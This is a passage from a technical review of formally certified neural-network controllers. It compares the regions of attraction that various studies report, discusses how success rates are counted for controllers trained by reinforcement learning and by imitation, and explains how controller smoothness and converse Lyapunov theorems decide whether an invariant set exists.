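| Planar quadrotor (6) | – | 2.33 ± 0.47 (100%) | 44.5 ± 18.4 (80%) | 6.64 ± 4.67 million (100%) | 150,000 | Counterexample search |
| Ducted fan (6) | – | – | – | 43,100 ± 18,600 (100%) | – | Counterexample search |
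| Quadrotor in three dimensions (12) | – | – | – | 1.17 ± 0.64 billion (100%) | – | Simulation |

The double integrator is a mass that a limited force pushes along a line. The planar aircraft takes off vertically and moves in a vertical plane.

Some of the means seem to include only successful runs. For the double integrator, two of the five runs of the method by Shi and colleagues failed, yet the standard deviation is only 3 per cent of the mean. It would be far larger if the failed runs had been counted as zeros.

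A dash means that Li and colleagues have no result for that method on that plant. Their conference slides list two of these missing results as success rates of 0 per cent, but in the paper they write that the earlier methods did not cover those systems.

The gap for Wu and colleagues on the planar aircraft exists because training no longer succeeded after an error in their code was corrected. Their original paper reported a provably stable controller for this plant, but Yang and colleagues found the error. The check should have skipped only states whose coordinates are all below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped every state with at least one such coordinate. In a six-dimensional box with coordinates from −1 to 1, this excludes 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent of the volume from the check instead of a millionth.

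Reruns also differ from published models. The pendulum model that Yang and colleagues released has a certified area of 239, more than three times the rerun mean of 70.6. If the best published model replaces the rerun mean wherever its certified region is larger, the gain falls from 3.8 to 2.6 for the pendulum with a weak motor, from 330 to 227 for the cart, and from about 150,000 to 122,000 for the planar quadrotor.

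### Proofs, searches and simulations

For the planar aircraft and quadrotor, Shi and colleagues had formally proved their regions, whereas Li and colleagues tested theirs with simulations and a gradient search that found no counterexample. The largest gain between two formally proved regions is therefore the cart's 330. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues formally proved only that a smaller sublevel set is invariant. The volume of the quadrotor's region also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 70 per cent of the mean.

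The evidence is weakest for the quadrotor with twelve state variables, whose region passed only the test with a million simulated trajectories.

The formal proofs leave out a small sublevel set around the target. In the examples Li and colleagues list for the two-dimensional plants and the cart, this set fills less than 0.1 per cent of the region. The cube that Wu and colleagues exclude for the cart fills about 8 per cent.

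To find out which parts of the training matter, Li and colleagues removed parts of it on the cart and the planar quadrotor:

| Training | Simulation | Counterexample search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with random samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexample training only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, full method | 100% | 100% | 100% on the cart, no result on the quadrotor |

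After the first stage, the controllers worked from every starting state tested in simulation but failed every formal check. Counterexample training then made the cart's region provable. Since the penalties discourage large changes to V, this is good evidence that counterexample training narrows the proof gap and does not merely improve the controller. Li and colleagues do not report volumes for the intermediate networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

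Counterexample training on its own can fail if it starts from a poor controller, because removing one counterexample creates others, and they accumulate.

Training took between 15 and 51 minutes on the two-dimensional plants, 2.1 hours on the cart and 4.9 hours on the planar quadrotor. To verify the controllers, Li and colleagues extended alpha-beta-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the continuous-time condition. It took 3 to 4 seconds for each two-dimensional plant, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours, so alpha-beta-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster. On the cart, alpha-beta-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result.

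Shi and colleagues verified their discrete-time cart controller in 68 seconds, or in 2.7 seconds when the verifier started from the training cells. Their region was far smaller, and the discrete-time condition has no products of derivatives, so the times do not show which of the two training methods is better.

### How much of the growth comes from the box?

The earlier methods could not certify anything outside their boxes. Dividing both regions by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues used shows how much this mattered:

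| Plant | Box volume | Best earlier region as share of box | Region of Li and colleagues ÷ box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 576 | 85% | 5.1 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 576 | 53% | 2.0 |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 36 | 67% | 3.4 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 36 | 41% | 2.1 |
| Cart with a pole | 16 | 5.8% | 19 |
| Planar aircraft | 5,429 | 0.9% | 3.5 |
| Planar quadrotor | 5,429 | 0.8% | 1,220 |

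For the pendulum with a strong motor, the earlier region already filled 85 per cent of its box. Even a perfect controller and certificate could have enlarged it by a factor of at most 1.18 within that box, so the sixfold gain comes almost entirely from the larger box. If the box counts as the safety constraint, the earlier certificate was not very conservative, since its volume ratio was at least 0.85.

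The earlier regions for the cart, aircraft and quadrotor filled only a small part of their boxes, so better controllers or certificates could have enlarged them greatly. It is unknown how much of the new regions lies inside the old boxes, or how much of the gain comes from each source.

Later results on the pendulum also suggest that the box contributes to the difference in area. With PLNet certificates and the ring expansion, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) formally certified a mean area of 821 in discrete time, 1.7 times the mean of Shi and colleagues. The area of Li and colleagues is 3.6 times this new mean, compared with 6.0 times the mean of Shi and colleagues. In a single run with a stricter limit on how stretched the sublevel sets could be, the area reached 1,511, about half that of Li and colleagues.

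For path tracking with the wide steering range, the quadratic certificates of Ledesma Martin and Pauli reached 55.8, which reduces the lead from 5.1 to 2.2. However, the plants may differ. The turn rate needed to follow the circle depends on the vehicle's distance from the path in the equations that Ledesma Martin and Pauli print, but on the vehicle's heading in those of Li and colleagues.

A larger volume isn't always more useful. The pendulum's speed in the final box of Li and colleagues ranges from −120 to 120 rad/s, so a region with an area of 2,946 must span an average of at least 12.3 radians in angle. That is almost two full turns, so the region counts many physical positions more than once. The older box, with angles from −12 to 12 radians, has the same problem. For the double integrator, some controller can bring the mass to rest at the target from any state, so the largest possible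 region is the whole plane. A certified area of 302.5 therefore mainly reflects how far training expanded the box.

The methods also model time differently. The earlier ones use discrete time, with steps of 0.05 seconds for most of these plants, while Li and colleagues assume that the controller reacts continuously. A system that converges in continuous time can diverge in discrete steps. For example, ẋ = −x³ diverges under Euler's method when it starts far from zero. At 120 rad/s, the pendulum turns by 6 radians in one 0.05-second step, so a continuous-time certificate for these speeds gives little assurance about a controller that acts only 20 times a second.

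None of these comparisons measures the controllers' true regions, so a larger certified region does not imply a higher volume ratio. A new controller's certified region might be 300 times as large as the old one's while its true region is 1,000 times as large, which would make its proof more conservative than the old one's.

Indirect evidence suggests that the proof gap of Li and colleagues is small on the two-dimensional plants. In their examples, they verify sublevel sets up to V = 0.98 or 0.99, and an exact solution of Zubov's equation would reach 1 at the edge of the true region. But the trained V only approximates this solution, so these levels do not measure the gap.

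### An error at the target state

Li and colleagues compared their method only with discrete-time ones. They left out two earlier continuous-time methods because neither ensures that the plant can rest at the target.

A vehicle on a circular path must keep its wheels turned, so the controller's output at the target must be a particular non-zero value. The code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* uses a controller whose output there is always zero, so the vehicle drifts away from the target and cannot converge to it. The same kind of controller is correct for the pendulum, which needs no torque when it is upright and at rest.

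*Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024) does not fix the controller's output at the target either. Li and colleagues tested the paper's released controllers and found that none had the right output there. The double-integrator controller outputs 0.373 at the origin instead of zero, which pushes the mass away from its target.

The proof does not rule this out because it excludes a small ball around the origin. If the proof is otherwise correct, V still decreases everywhere else in the region, so every trajectory reaches the ball. V cannot decrease at a resting point, so any resting point in the region must lie in the ball. The error therefore invalidates the claim that trajectories converge to the origin, but the proof can still guarantee the weaker result that they reach its neighbourhood.

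Wang and Fazlyab report certified regions two to four times as large as those of other methods, including an LQR. They certify the LQR only on sublevel sets where the controller's output never reaches the input limit. A clipped LQR often still works far outside such a set, so part of the gain over the LQR may come from this stricter test.

*LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses a language model to write certificates, reports the same error in a path-tracking controller that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022. The original proof covered a disc except for a hole of radius 0.1 at its centre. *LLM2Cert* also covers the hole and requires the correct output at the target.

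Li and colleagues build this requirement into the controller:

u(x) = c × tanh(N(x) − N(0) + artanh(u*/c)),

where N is a neural network, c the input limit and u* the input that holds the plant at the target. At x = 0 the two network terms cancel, so the output is exactly u* whatever the weights are.

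## How often do invariance proofs succeed for reinforcement-learning and imitation-trained controllers?

Reported success rates run from one certificate in five attempts to 100 per cent, but studies define success differently. The 100 per cent rates for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning come from checks at sampled states, which are not proofs. Formal proofs have succeeded for polynomial controllers trained by reinforcement learning and for small networks that imitate an expert, but there have been too few attempts to give a reliable rate.

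### What a success rate can count

Studies of learned controllers count successes in four different units:

- *Training runs.* Researchers repeat the training with different random seeds and count the runs whose controller passes the verifier.
- *Controllers.* Researchers train one controller for each plant or network size and count how many of them receive a certificate.
- *Cells.* A verifier divides a region into cells and proves the condition on some of them.
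- *Sampled states.* A program evaluates the condition, or simulates a trajectory, from randomly chosen states.

An invariance proof has to cover the whole region it certifies. Even if a verifier succeeds on 99 per cent of the cells, a trajectory can move from a verified cell into an unverified one, so the certified region has to be a sublevel set that does not overlap any failed cell.

### Reinforcement learning: checks at sampled states

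Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a *policy*, to minimize cost over time. Many algorithms also train a *value function* J, which estimates the total future cost from each state. This cost is usually low near the target and higher elsewhere, so J is a natural first candidate for a Lyapunov function.

Long and colleagues built certificates from the value functions of controllers trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. They left the controllers unchanged and trained a second network φ to correct J:

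V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

where β is a small positive constant. Whatever the weights of φ are, this V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the only open question is whether it decreases. They used the multi-step condition, which lets V rise temporarily, with 15 steps for a pendulum and 20 for a cart with a pole. A third network sets the weights of the steps for each state.

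Both tasks are hard. The pendulum's motor can exert only a fifth of gravity's maximum torque, so the pendulum must swing back and forth to reach the top. The test covered every angle and all speeds up to 8 rad/s, whereas formal proofs for such weak motors have typically covered only states near the upright position.

The condition held at every test state for five of the six combinations of controller and task. These were PPO, SAC and TD-MPC on the pendulum, with 10,000 test states, and SAC and TD-MPC on the cart, with 1,000,000. PPO is missing from the cart result because its controller failed to stabilise the cart from some starting states. No certificate could have covered the whole state space for that controller, so the failure was due to the controller and not the proof method.

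By the 3/n rule, 10,000 successes limit violations to about 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's state space, and a million limit them to about 0.0003 per cent of the cart's. Because the cart has more dimensions, its larger sample could still miss a patch of violations 4 per cent as wide as the state space, compared with 1.7 per cent for the pendulum. The check also leaves out a small ball around the target, because controllers trained by reinforcement learning often settle near the target instead of exactly on it.

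After the first training stage, Li and colleagues' controllers worked from every simulated starting state but failed every formal check.

To turn the sampled result into a proof, a verifier would have to bound V up to 15 or 20 steps ahead, passing its bounds through the controller and the plant at every step, and through the value, correction and weighting networks. Long and colleagues call this computationally challenging with existing tools. Their formal proofs cover only co-trained controllers, with at most three steps and fixed weights.

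Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) report a different kind of sampled score in *MSACL*, which adds a learned Lyapunov function to SAC. During training, a penalty pushes this function to stay between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖² and to fall by 15 per cent at every step. They acknowledge that such a neural certificate gives no formal guarantee, and they evaluate the controllers by simulation from 100 fixed starting states.

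On a controlled Van der Pol oscillator, all five algorithms came within 0.01 of the target from every start, including plain SAC and PPO, whose training has no stability term. The trajectories then stayed within that distance for almost all of the remaining steps. On a pendulum, the MSACL controller came within 0.01 from 98 of the 100 starts. If the other two trajectories would never get that close, even with more time, no certificate for this controller can cover the whole set of starting states.

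Zhang and colleagues trained five controllers with each algorithm and tested only the one with the highest reward, so these scores don't measure how often training succeeds. If half of all runs produced a working controller, the best of five would work about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97).

### Reinforcement learning with verification in the loop

Formal results are available for simpler controllers. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of obtaining a certificate. The baseline was SVG, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the controller by differentiating the total reward through a model of the plant. The alternative combined the same kind of training with a search for a certificate, and also adjusted the controller when that search failed.

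The search uses semidefinite or linear programming to look for a polynomial certificate. If no certificate exists for the current controller, the program relaxes all the conditions by a *slack* c and finds the smallest c that makes them solvable. Training then adjusts the controller to increase the reward and reduce c, and stops when c reaches zero.

A plant with one state variable shows why this helps. Take

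ẋ = x + u, with u = −θx and V(x) = x².

Along trajectories, V changes at the rate 2(1 − θ)x², so V is non-increasing only if 2(θ − 1) ≥ 0. At θ = 0.5 the left side is −1, so the smallest sufficient slack is 1. For any θ below 1 the slack is 2(1 − θ), which falls by 2 for each unit increase in θ. The failed search therefore shows that the controller should be changed by increasing θ, whereas an ordinary verifier would only report a failure.

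Wang and colleagues require only that a Lyapunov function satisfy V ≥ 0 and that V never increase. These conditions do not prove convergence, because V need not strictly decrease. In the example, the slack is zero at θ = 1, but the state does not move, so it does not converge.

They sought five certificates on four plants:

- a barrier function for a plant with two state variables that has to avoid a disc;
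- a Lyapunov function for a pendulum;
- a barrier function and a Lyapunov function for a car that keeps its lane, with four state variables;
- a Lyapunov function for the attitude of a rotating body, with six state variables and three input torques.

Training with verification in the loop found all five certificates with either kind of program. SVG found only one, the Lyapunov function for the car, even though the search for a certificate ran at every training iteration. For the pendulum, the search never found a Lyapunov polynomial of degree 6 or lower for any SVG controller, while training with verification in the loop found one of degree 2.

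In one of SVG's four failures, on the plant with the disc, the controller steered into the forbidden area, so no certificate could exist. In the other three, the search found no certificate up to degree 6, which may mean that the controller was bad or that its certificate had a different form. Sums of squares cannot represent every positive polynomial, so the search can miss even a low-degree certificate.

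The pendulum was also easier than the usual upright one. In the equation as printed, gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the target angle, as it does for a pendulum that hangs down. With no control at all, and with the mass and length of 1 used in the study, the energy

E = φ̇²/2 + g(1 − cos φ)

changes at the rate −0.1φ̇², because of friction. It therefore meets the study's definition of a Lyapunov function, and it has degree 2 in the variables the search uses (the speed, the sine and the cosine). If the printed sign is correct, SVG turned a plant with a simple certificate into a closed loop for which the search found none. That supports the case for verification during training, but it does not show that the method would work for an upright pendulum with a weak motor.

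These results are also limited to polynomial controllers with few terms (linear for the car, cubic for the rotating body), not neural networks. Both methods had to estimate some of the plant's parameters during training, so each certificate holds for the estimated plant. Wang and colleagues note that the estimates may differ slightly from the true values and suggest treating a known bound on this error as a disturbance.

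### How a proof carries over from an expert

An imitation-trained network copies the decisions of an expert, often a predictive controller. Such an expert usually comes with a proof of its own. If κ(x) is the expert's input and π(x) the network's, the network's error is e(x) = π(x) − κ(x), and the closed loop becomes

x⁺ = f(x, κ(x) + e(x)).

An imitation-trained network's closed loop is the expert's closed loop with the network's error added to the input as a disturbance. If the expert's invariant set remains invariant under every disturbance up to some size, and the network's error never exceeds that size, the set is also invariant under the network.

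For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, the expert controller u = −1.5x halves the state at each step. If an imitation-trained controller's input differs from the expert's by at most γ, a state in the interval from −1 to 1 moves to within 0.5 + γ of the origin. The interval is therefore invariant if γ ≤ 0.5.

The state converges to the target if |e(x)| ≤ L|x| everywhere, with L below 0.5, so the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target. A small error alone does not guarantee convergence. With a constant error of 0.1, the state settles at 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Convergence can also fail when the error vanishes at the target. Suppose e(x) = 0.6x for |x| ≤ 0.1, and the error stays at ±0.06 further out. The largest error is only 0.06, far below 0.5, but close to the target the state grows by 10 per cent per step, and it ends up at 0.12 or −0.12.

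*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) applies this argument to a power converter whose state is a current and a voltage. The controller must supply a new input every 100 microseconds, and one of the paper's networks took at most 27.5 microseconds to compute it on an inexpensive microcontroller.

In one study, researchers designed a predictive controller that withstands any input disturbance up to 0.1, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of its decisions. Both controllers are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can represent them exactly and compute the largest difference between them, which was 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the network respects the constraints from every state for which the predictive controller's optimisation problem has a solution, and it brings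 the state to a small invariant set around the target. To prove convergence to the target itself, the researchers switch to a linear controller inside that set.

This tolerance requires the expert to keep a margin from the state and input limits, which shrinks the set of states it can handle. Schwan and colleagues doubled the expert's planning horizon from 10 to 20 steps to enlarge this set. The certified region is exactly the expert's set, so any other states the network could handle remain uncertified.

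### Using the expert's cost as a certificate

A second method uses the optimal cost J\*(x) of the expert, a predictive controller that minimises a total cost, as a Lyapunov function for the network. It checks whether J\* falls at every step under the network's inputs. The expert does not need a built-in margin, and the network's inputs do not need to resemble the expert's.

Schwan and colleagues also use a slightly stricter condition that avoids computing J\* at the next state. The network picks an input u₀ at state x₀, and the program finds the lowest-cost plan that begins with u₀. This plan's cost must exceed J\*(x₀) by less than ℓ(x₀, u₀), the cost of the first step. After that step, the rest of the plan is still available and costs at most the whole plan's cost minus ℓ(x₀, u₀), which is less than J\*(x₀). J\* is therefore lower at the next state than at x₀.

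The plant x⁺ = 2x + u shows how much imitation error the test can tolerate. For the cost x² + u², the optimal input is u = −1.618x and the optimal cost is J\*(x) = 4.236x². Under a different linear controller u = −kx, the next state is (2 − k)x, so J\* falls if (2 − k)² < 1. This holds for 1 < k < 3, exactly the gains that stabilise the plant. An imitator's input may therefore differ from the expert's by more than a third and still pass.

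The converter gave a similar result. The test proved that a network imitating an ordinary predictive controller was stable, even though its largest error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the input's range of 0 to 1. This error occurred at a voltage of 6.79, close to the limit of 7 and far from the target of 5. J\* is large there, and a poor input can still reduce it.

But this proof certifies only that some region around the target is invariant. Finding its size requires a separate calculation, which looks for a sublevel set where J\* decreases throughout and the network's control input always leads to a feasible plan. The calculation uses the network's Lipschitz constant to bound its control inputs within a ball around the target. Schwan and colleagues describe the resulting region as very conservative.

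### How the size of the network changes the outcome

Schwan and colleagues also varied the number of layers and neurons in their networks. They trained each network on 1,000 decisions of a predictive controller. The plant was a double integrator with inputs between −1 and 1. They compared their test with Fabiani and Goulart's earlier test, which relies on the size and steepness of the error.

The earlier test proves that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target if the error stays below 0.1673, which networks above a certain size achieved. Proving convergence requires an error below 0.0010 and, near the target, an error whose Lipschitz constant is below 0.0436. No network met the 0.0010 limit, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high. More neurons reduce the largest error but don't necessarily make the error smoother, since an error that rises by only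 0.001 still has a slope of 1 if it does so over a distance of 0.001.

Directly checking that J\* decreases proved convergence for most of the same networks, including very small ones that had failed even the earlier test's weaker condition. The exceptions had one hidden layer with 8 to 12 neurons. Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to the randomness of training and expect more careful training to fix them. This explanation is plausible, since even smaller errors in the data or a different starting point can change the final network, but confirming it would require repeated training runs at each size.

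A larger network can make a proof easier by copying the expert more closely, but it also makes the proof slower to compute. In timing tests, the time to solve the mixed-integer program grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. A longer planning horizon also slowed the program, because it adds constraints to the expert's optimisation problem, and each constraint, like each neuron, adds a 0-or-1 variable. The number of state variables has no such direct effect. The statistical alternative was no faster. Schwan and colleagues cite a problem of similar size for which it took about 500 hours to reach 99 per cent confidence.

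### Ellipsoids for networks that imitate predictive control

Semidefinite programming avoids the 0-or-1 variables but replaces the network with a looser description. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, used it to find an ellipsoidal invariant set for one imitation-trained network. The plant was an unstable version of the double integrator:

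x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u,
x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u.

Both state variables had to stay between −5 and 5, and the input between −1 and 1. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and learned from 6,284 decisions of a predictive controller.

The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a square around the target and bound the input of every neuron for all states in the square.
2. Treat neurons that are always on or always off as exactly linear. For each of the others, allow any slope between 0 and 1 from one input to another.
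3. Search for a quadratic function V that does not increase under any behaviour these rules allow. The largest sublevel set of V that fits in the square is then invariant.

In a larger square, more neurons can be either on or off, so the rules allow more behaviour that the real network never shows. Hashemi and colleagues found that the proof works up to a half-width of 0.669, by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes.

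An ellipse in this square has an area of at most π × 0.669² = 1.41, or 1.4 per cent of the permitted states. This is not the ratio of the certified set to the true safe region, because no controller can keep x₂ within bounds from every permitted state. If x₂ exceeds 2.5, then 1.2x₂ − 0.5 exceeds x₂, so x₂ keeps growing whatever the input. Likewise, x₂ keeps falling if it starts below −2.5. These two bands contain half of the permitted states, so the ellipse's share of the states that some controller could keep safe is at least twice its share of the permitted states. It is unknown how far the network's own safe region extends beyond the ellipse.

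### Safety by construction

Another approach avoids verifying the network. In *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control*, Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg (2020) point out that a plain network that imitates a predictive controller is not guaranteed to respect the constraints. They study networks with a final layer that replaces an unsafe input with the nearest safe one. An input is safe if it keeps the next state in the maximal controlled invariant set. By definition, every state in this set has such an input, so the set is invariant whatever the rest of the network computes.

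For x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the maximal controlled invariant set runs from −1 to 1. At x = 0.8, the next state stays in the set only if u is between −1 and −0.6. If the network outputs −0.3, the final layer changes it to −0.6 and the next state is exactly 1. From there the only safe input is −1, which keeps the state at 1, so it stays safe but never reaches the target. One design that Winqvist and colleagues study adds a linear-quadratic regulator's output to the network's to encourage stability.

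With this layer, the certified region is the whole maximal controlled invariant set, so both the proof gap and the controller gap for safety disappear. The method requires computing that set in advance and solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The algorithm that computes the set is not guaranteed to finish in general, but it did for the linear plant in the study. A success rate for such controllers would measure how often this computation works, not how well the network learned.

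### Can the counts rank the training methods?

The table lists results in different units separately. The co-training row gives the range that Li and colleagues report for plants with two or four state variables, excluding methods without a result.

| Unit | Training and plant | Study | Successes | Proof over a region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled states | PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, pendulum | Long and colleagues | 10,000 of 10,000 | No |
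| Sampled states | SAC and TD-MPC, cart with a pole | Long and colleagues | 1,000,000 of 1,000,000 | No |
| Simulated starts | MSACL, best of five runs, pendulum | Zhang and colleagues | 98 of 100 | No |
| Certificates | SVG, four plants | Wang and colleagues | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Certificates | Verification in the loop, four plants | Wang and colleagues | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Controllers | Imitation, power converter | Schwan and colleagues | 2 of 2 | Yes |
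| Controllers | Imitation, double integrator, various network sizes | Schwan and colleagues | All except one-layer networks with 8 to 12 neurons | Yes |
| Controllers | Imitation, unstable double integrator | Hashemi and colleagues | 1 of 1 | Yes, in a small region |
| Training runs | Co-training, several plants | Li and colleagues | 20 to 100 per cent of five runs | Yes |

These figures do not support a ranking of reinforcement learning, imitation and co-training, because the formal counts are tiny. Even if the five certificates were independent trials, five successes out of five would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a method that fails 45 per cent of the time. One success out of one is compatible with a method that fails 95 per cent of the time.

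Researchers rarely publish the controllers they failed to verify, so the total number of attempts is usually unknown. A paper that presents one verified network may follow many failed attempts. These omissions raise the apparent success rate of every method, but not necessarily by the same amount.

A success rate also depends on how large a region the proof has to cover. The network of Hashemi and colleagues counts as a success for a square of half-width 0.66 and as a failure for one of 0.68. If a smooth closed loop has a stable linear approximation at the target, a small enough region always has a quadratic certificate, so almost any method could reach 100 per cent if the required region were shrunk enough. The sampled checks on the pendulum covered its whole swing-up, while most of the formal proofs covered smaller regions or simpler plants.

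Whether a proof succeeds also depends on the time limit and the solver. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allowed 15 minutes per run. The cart proof of Li and colleagues took 21 hours, so it would have failed under that limit. In a timing test by Wang and colleagues, the semidefinite search for the rotating body ran out of time at degrees 5 and 6, but the linear program finished.

Network size also confounds the comparison. The controllers in the MSACL comparison have 512 hidden neurons, against 100 in the converter network that Schwan and colleagues verified. Solution times for mixed-integer proofs grow exponentially with network size, so a proof might succeed for the imitation-trained controller and fail for the reinforcement-learning controller only because the second network is larger. The plants differ as well. The formal proofs for imitation concern linear plants, whose experts come with an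 exact optimal cost to use as a certificate. Reinforcement learning supplies only an approximate value function, often with discounted future costs.

The comparison between SVG and verification in the loop is stronger evidence, because both methods were tested on the same plants with the same certificate search. It suggests that feedback from a verifier during training makes a certificate easier to find, at least for polynomial controllers. The ablation by Li and colleagues suggests the same for neural networks, since counterexample training made a previously unprovable cart controller provable.

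To rank the training methods, an experiment would have to use the same plant, network size, region, verifier and time limit for each method and count every run. It would also need far more than five runs. Distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one takes about 30 runs per method, at a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

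## How does a controller's smoothness decide whether an invariant set exists?

A proof can fail because the closed loop has no invariant set to certify, and the shape of the controller is often the reason. It helps to separate three questions:

- Does the closed loop have an invariant set that is larger than a single state and fits within the safety constraint?
- Is the target *asymptotically stable*, meaning that nearby states stay nearby and converge to it?
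- Does a continuous function exist that certifies the invariance or the convergence?

The same controller can have an invariant set and an unstable target, or a stable target and no continuous certificate.

### One plant and every slope

The plant x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 is simple enough to settle all three questions. Let the controller be u = −kx, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. As a network with two ReLU neurons, it is

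u = ReLU(1 − kx) − ReLU(−1 − kx) − 1.

Its Lipschitz constant is the slope k. (Schwan and colleagues write clipping with one ReLU inside another, which lets their mixed-integer programs include actuator limits.) The closed loop has three pieces:

x⁺ = (2 − k)x if |x| ≤ 1/k,
x⁺ = 2x − 1 if x > 1/k,
x⁺ = 2x + 1 if x < −1/k.

| Slope | Invariant intervals [−r, r] | Behaviour near the target |
|---|---|---|
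| k < 1 | None | States move away |
| k = 1 | Every r up to 1 | States stay where they are |
| 1 < k < 3 | Every r up to 1 | States converge |
| k = 3 | Every r up to 1 | States flip sign at each step |
| k > 3 | r from 1 − 2/k to 1 | States move away |

A controller with slope k below 1 reacts too weakly to stop a small state from growing, because each step multiplies the state by 2 − k, which is more than 1. Clipping starts only when x exceeds 1/k, which is also more than 1, and no permitted input can stop the growth there. Every trajectory except the one that starts at the origin therefore grows without limit.

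For slopes between 1 and 3, the region of attraction is exactly the open interval (−1, 1). States within 1/k of the origin move closer to it at every step. Between 1/k and 1, a state's distance from 1 doubles at every step, because 1 − x⁺ = 2(1 − x). With k = 2, for example, a state at 0.9 moves to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. The states 1 and −1 stay fixed, and everything beyond them diverges. The function V(x) = x² decreases at every state in (−1, 1) except the origin, so even this simple certificate can cover as much of the region as desired.

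When k is above 3, the controller overcorrects. With k = 4, a state at 0.1 moves to −0.2, then to 0.4, and keeps alternating between those two values. The target is unstable, but every trajectory that starts in (−1, 1) stays there. The largest overshoot comes from the state 1/k, which moves to 2/k − 1. An invariant interval [−r, r] must contain this overshoot, so r must be at least 1 − 2/k. It can't exceed 1, because states beyond 1 diverge.

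Whether this matters depends on the safety constraint. If the constraint is |x| ≤ 1.5, the slopes 2.9 and 3.1 have the same true safe region, the interval from −1 to 1. If it is |x| ≤ 0.3, the whole permitted interval is safe with a slope of 2.9, because each step multiplies the state by −0.9. A slope of 3.1 multiplies it by −1.1, so every state except the origin eventually violates the constraint, and the true safe region shrinks to that single point.

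### What the Lipschitz constant decides

For this plant, no controller with a Lipschitz constant L below 1 has a useful invariant set. One step multiplies the distance between any two states by at least 2 − L, which is greater than 1 when L is below 1. Any two trajectories then move apart forever, so a bounded invariant set can contain only one state. This threshold depends on the plant. For x⁺ = 0.5x + u, the constant controller u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the state converges to the origin from every starting point.

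Above the threshold, the constant settles nothing. Three controllers for the original plant have a Lipschitz constant of 1,000:

- The controller u = 1000x, clipped, pushes in the wrong direction, and every state except the origin diverges.
- The controller u = −1000x, clipped, makes the target unstable, but the intervals with r from 0.998 to 1 are invariant.
- The third controller is u = −2x, clipped, with one narrow defect. Within 0.0001 of x = 0.7, the output rises from −1 to −0.9 and falls back again. The state 0.7 now moves to 0.5 instead of 0.4, and then to 0. The region of attraction is still (−1, 1).

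The Lipschitz constant does not give the sign or location of the controller's steepest slope. Stability near the target depends on the slope there, and invariance depends on where states near the edge of the set go next.

### Converse theorems

Lyapunov's theorem proves that a system is stable if a suitable function exists. A *converse* theorem proves that a stable system has such a function, and so shows whether there is a certificate to search for. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys more than a century of these results.

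The linear case is algebraic. For x⁺ = Ax, the target is asymptotically stable if and only if the equation

AᵀPA − P = −Q

has a positive definite solution P for any positive definite Q. The function V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. Near the target, the clipped controller gives A = 2 − k, so

P = Q/(1 − (2 − k)²).

This is positive exactly when k is between 1 and 3. At k = 2.9 it is 5.3Q, and at k = 4 it is −Q/3, which is useless as a certificate.

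Massera built a Lyapunov function for nonlinear continuous-time systems from an integral over the future trajectory, like the one in the general solution of Zubov's equation. In separate papers submitted in 1955, Kurzweil and Massera later proved that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if the dynamics are continuous and the target is uniformly globally asymptotically stable.

A discrete-time version of Massera's construction adds up squared distances:

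V(x₀) = x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + …

Each step removes the first term, so V falls by exactly x₀². For the clipped controller with k = 2, V is 1.85 at x = 0.9 and 5.0 at x = 0.99, and it tends to infinity at the edge of the region of attraction, so its sublevel sets can cover as much of the region as desired. Like Zubov's theorem, the converse theorem proves that a good certificate exists but gives no practical way to find it.

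A neural network can approximate such a function. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, prove this for continuous-time plants with Lipschitz-continuous dynamics, a continuous controller and an asymptotically stable target. Given an invariant set inside the region of attraction, some network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions throughout that set except in an arbitrarily small volume and a small neighbourhood of the target. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons, and the paper's experiments used certificates with only six hidden neurons, so a failed search at that size would not show that no neural certificate exists.

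The converse, that every closed invariant set S has a barrier function, is almost trivial for invariance alone. Let h(x) be the distance from x to S. This function is continuous and zero exactly on S, so it is a valid barrier function even if the controller is discontinuous, but it gives no protection against disturbances.

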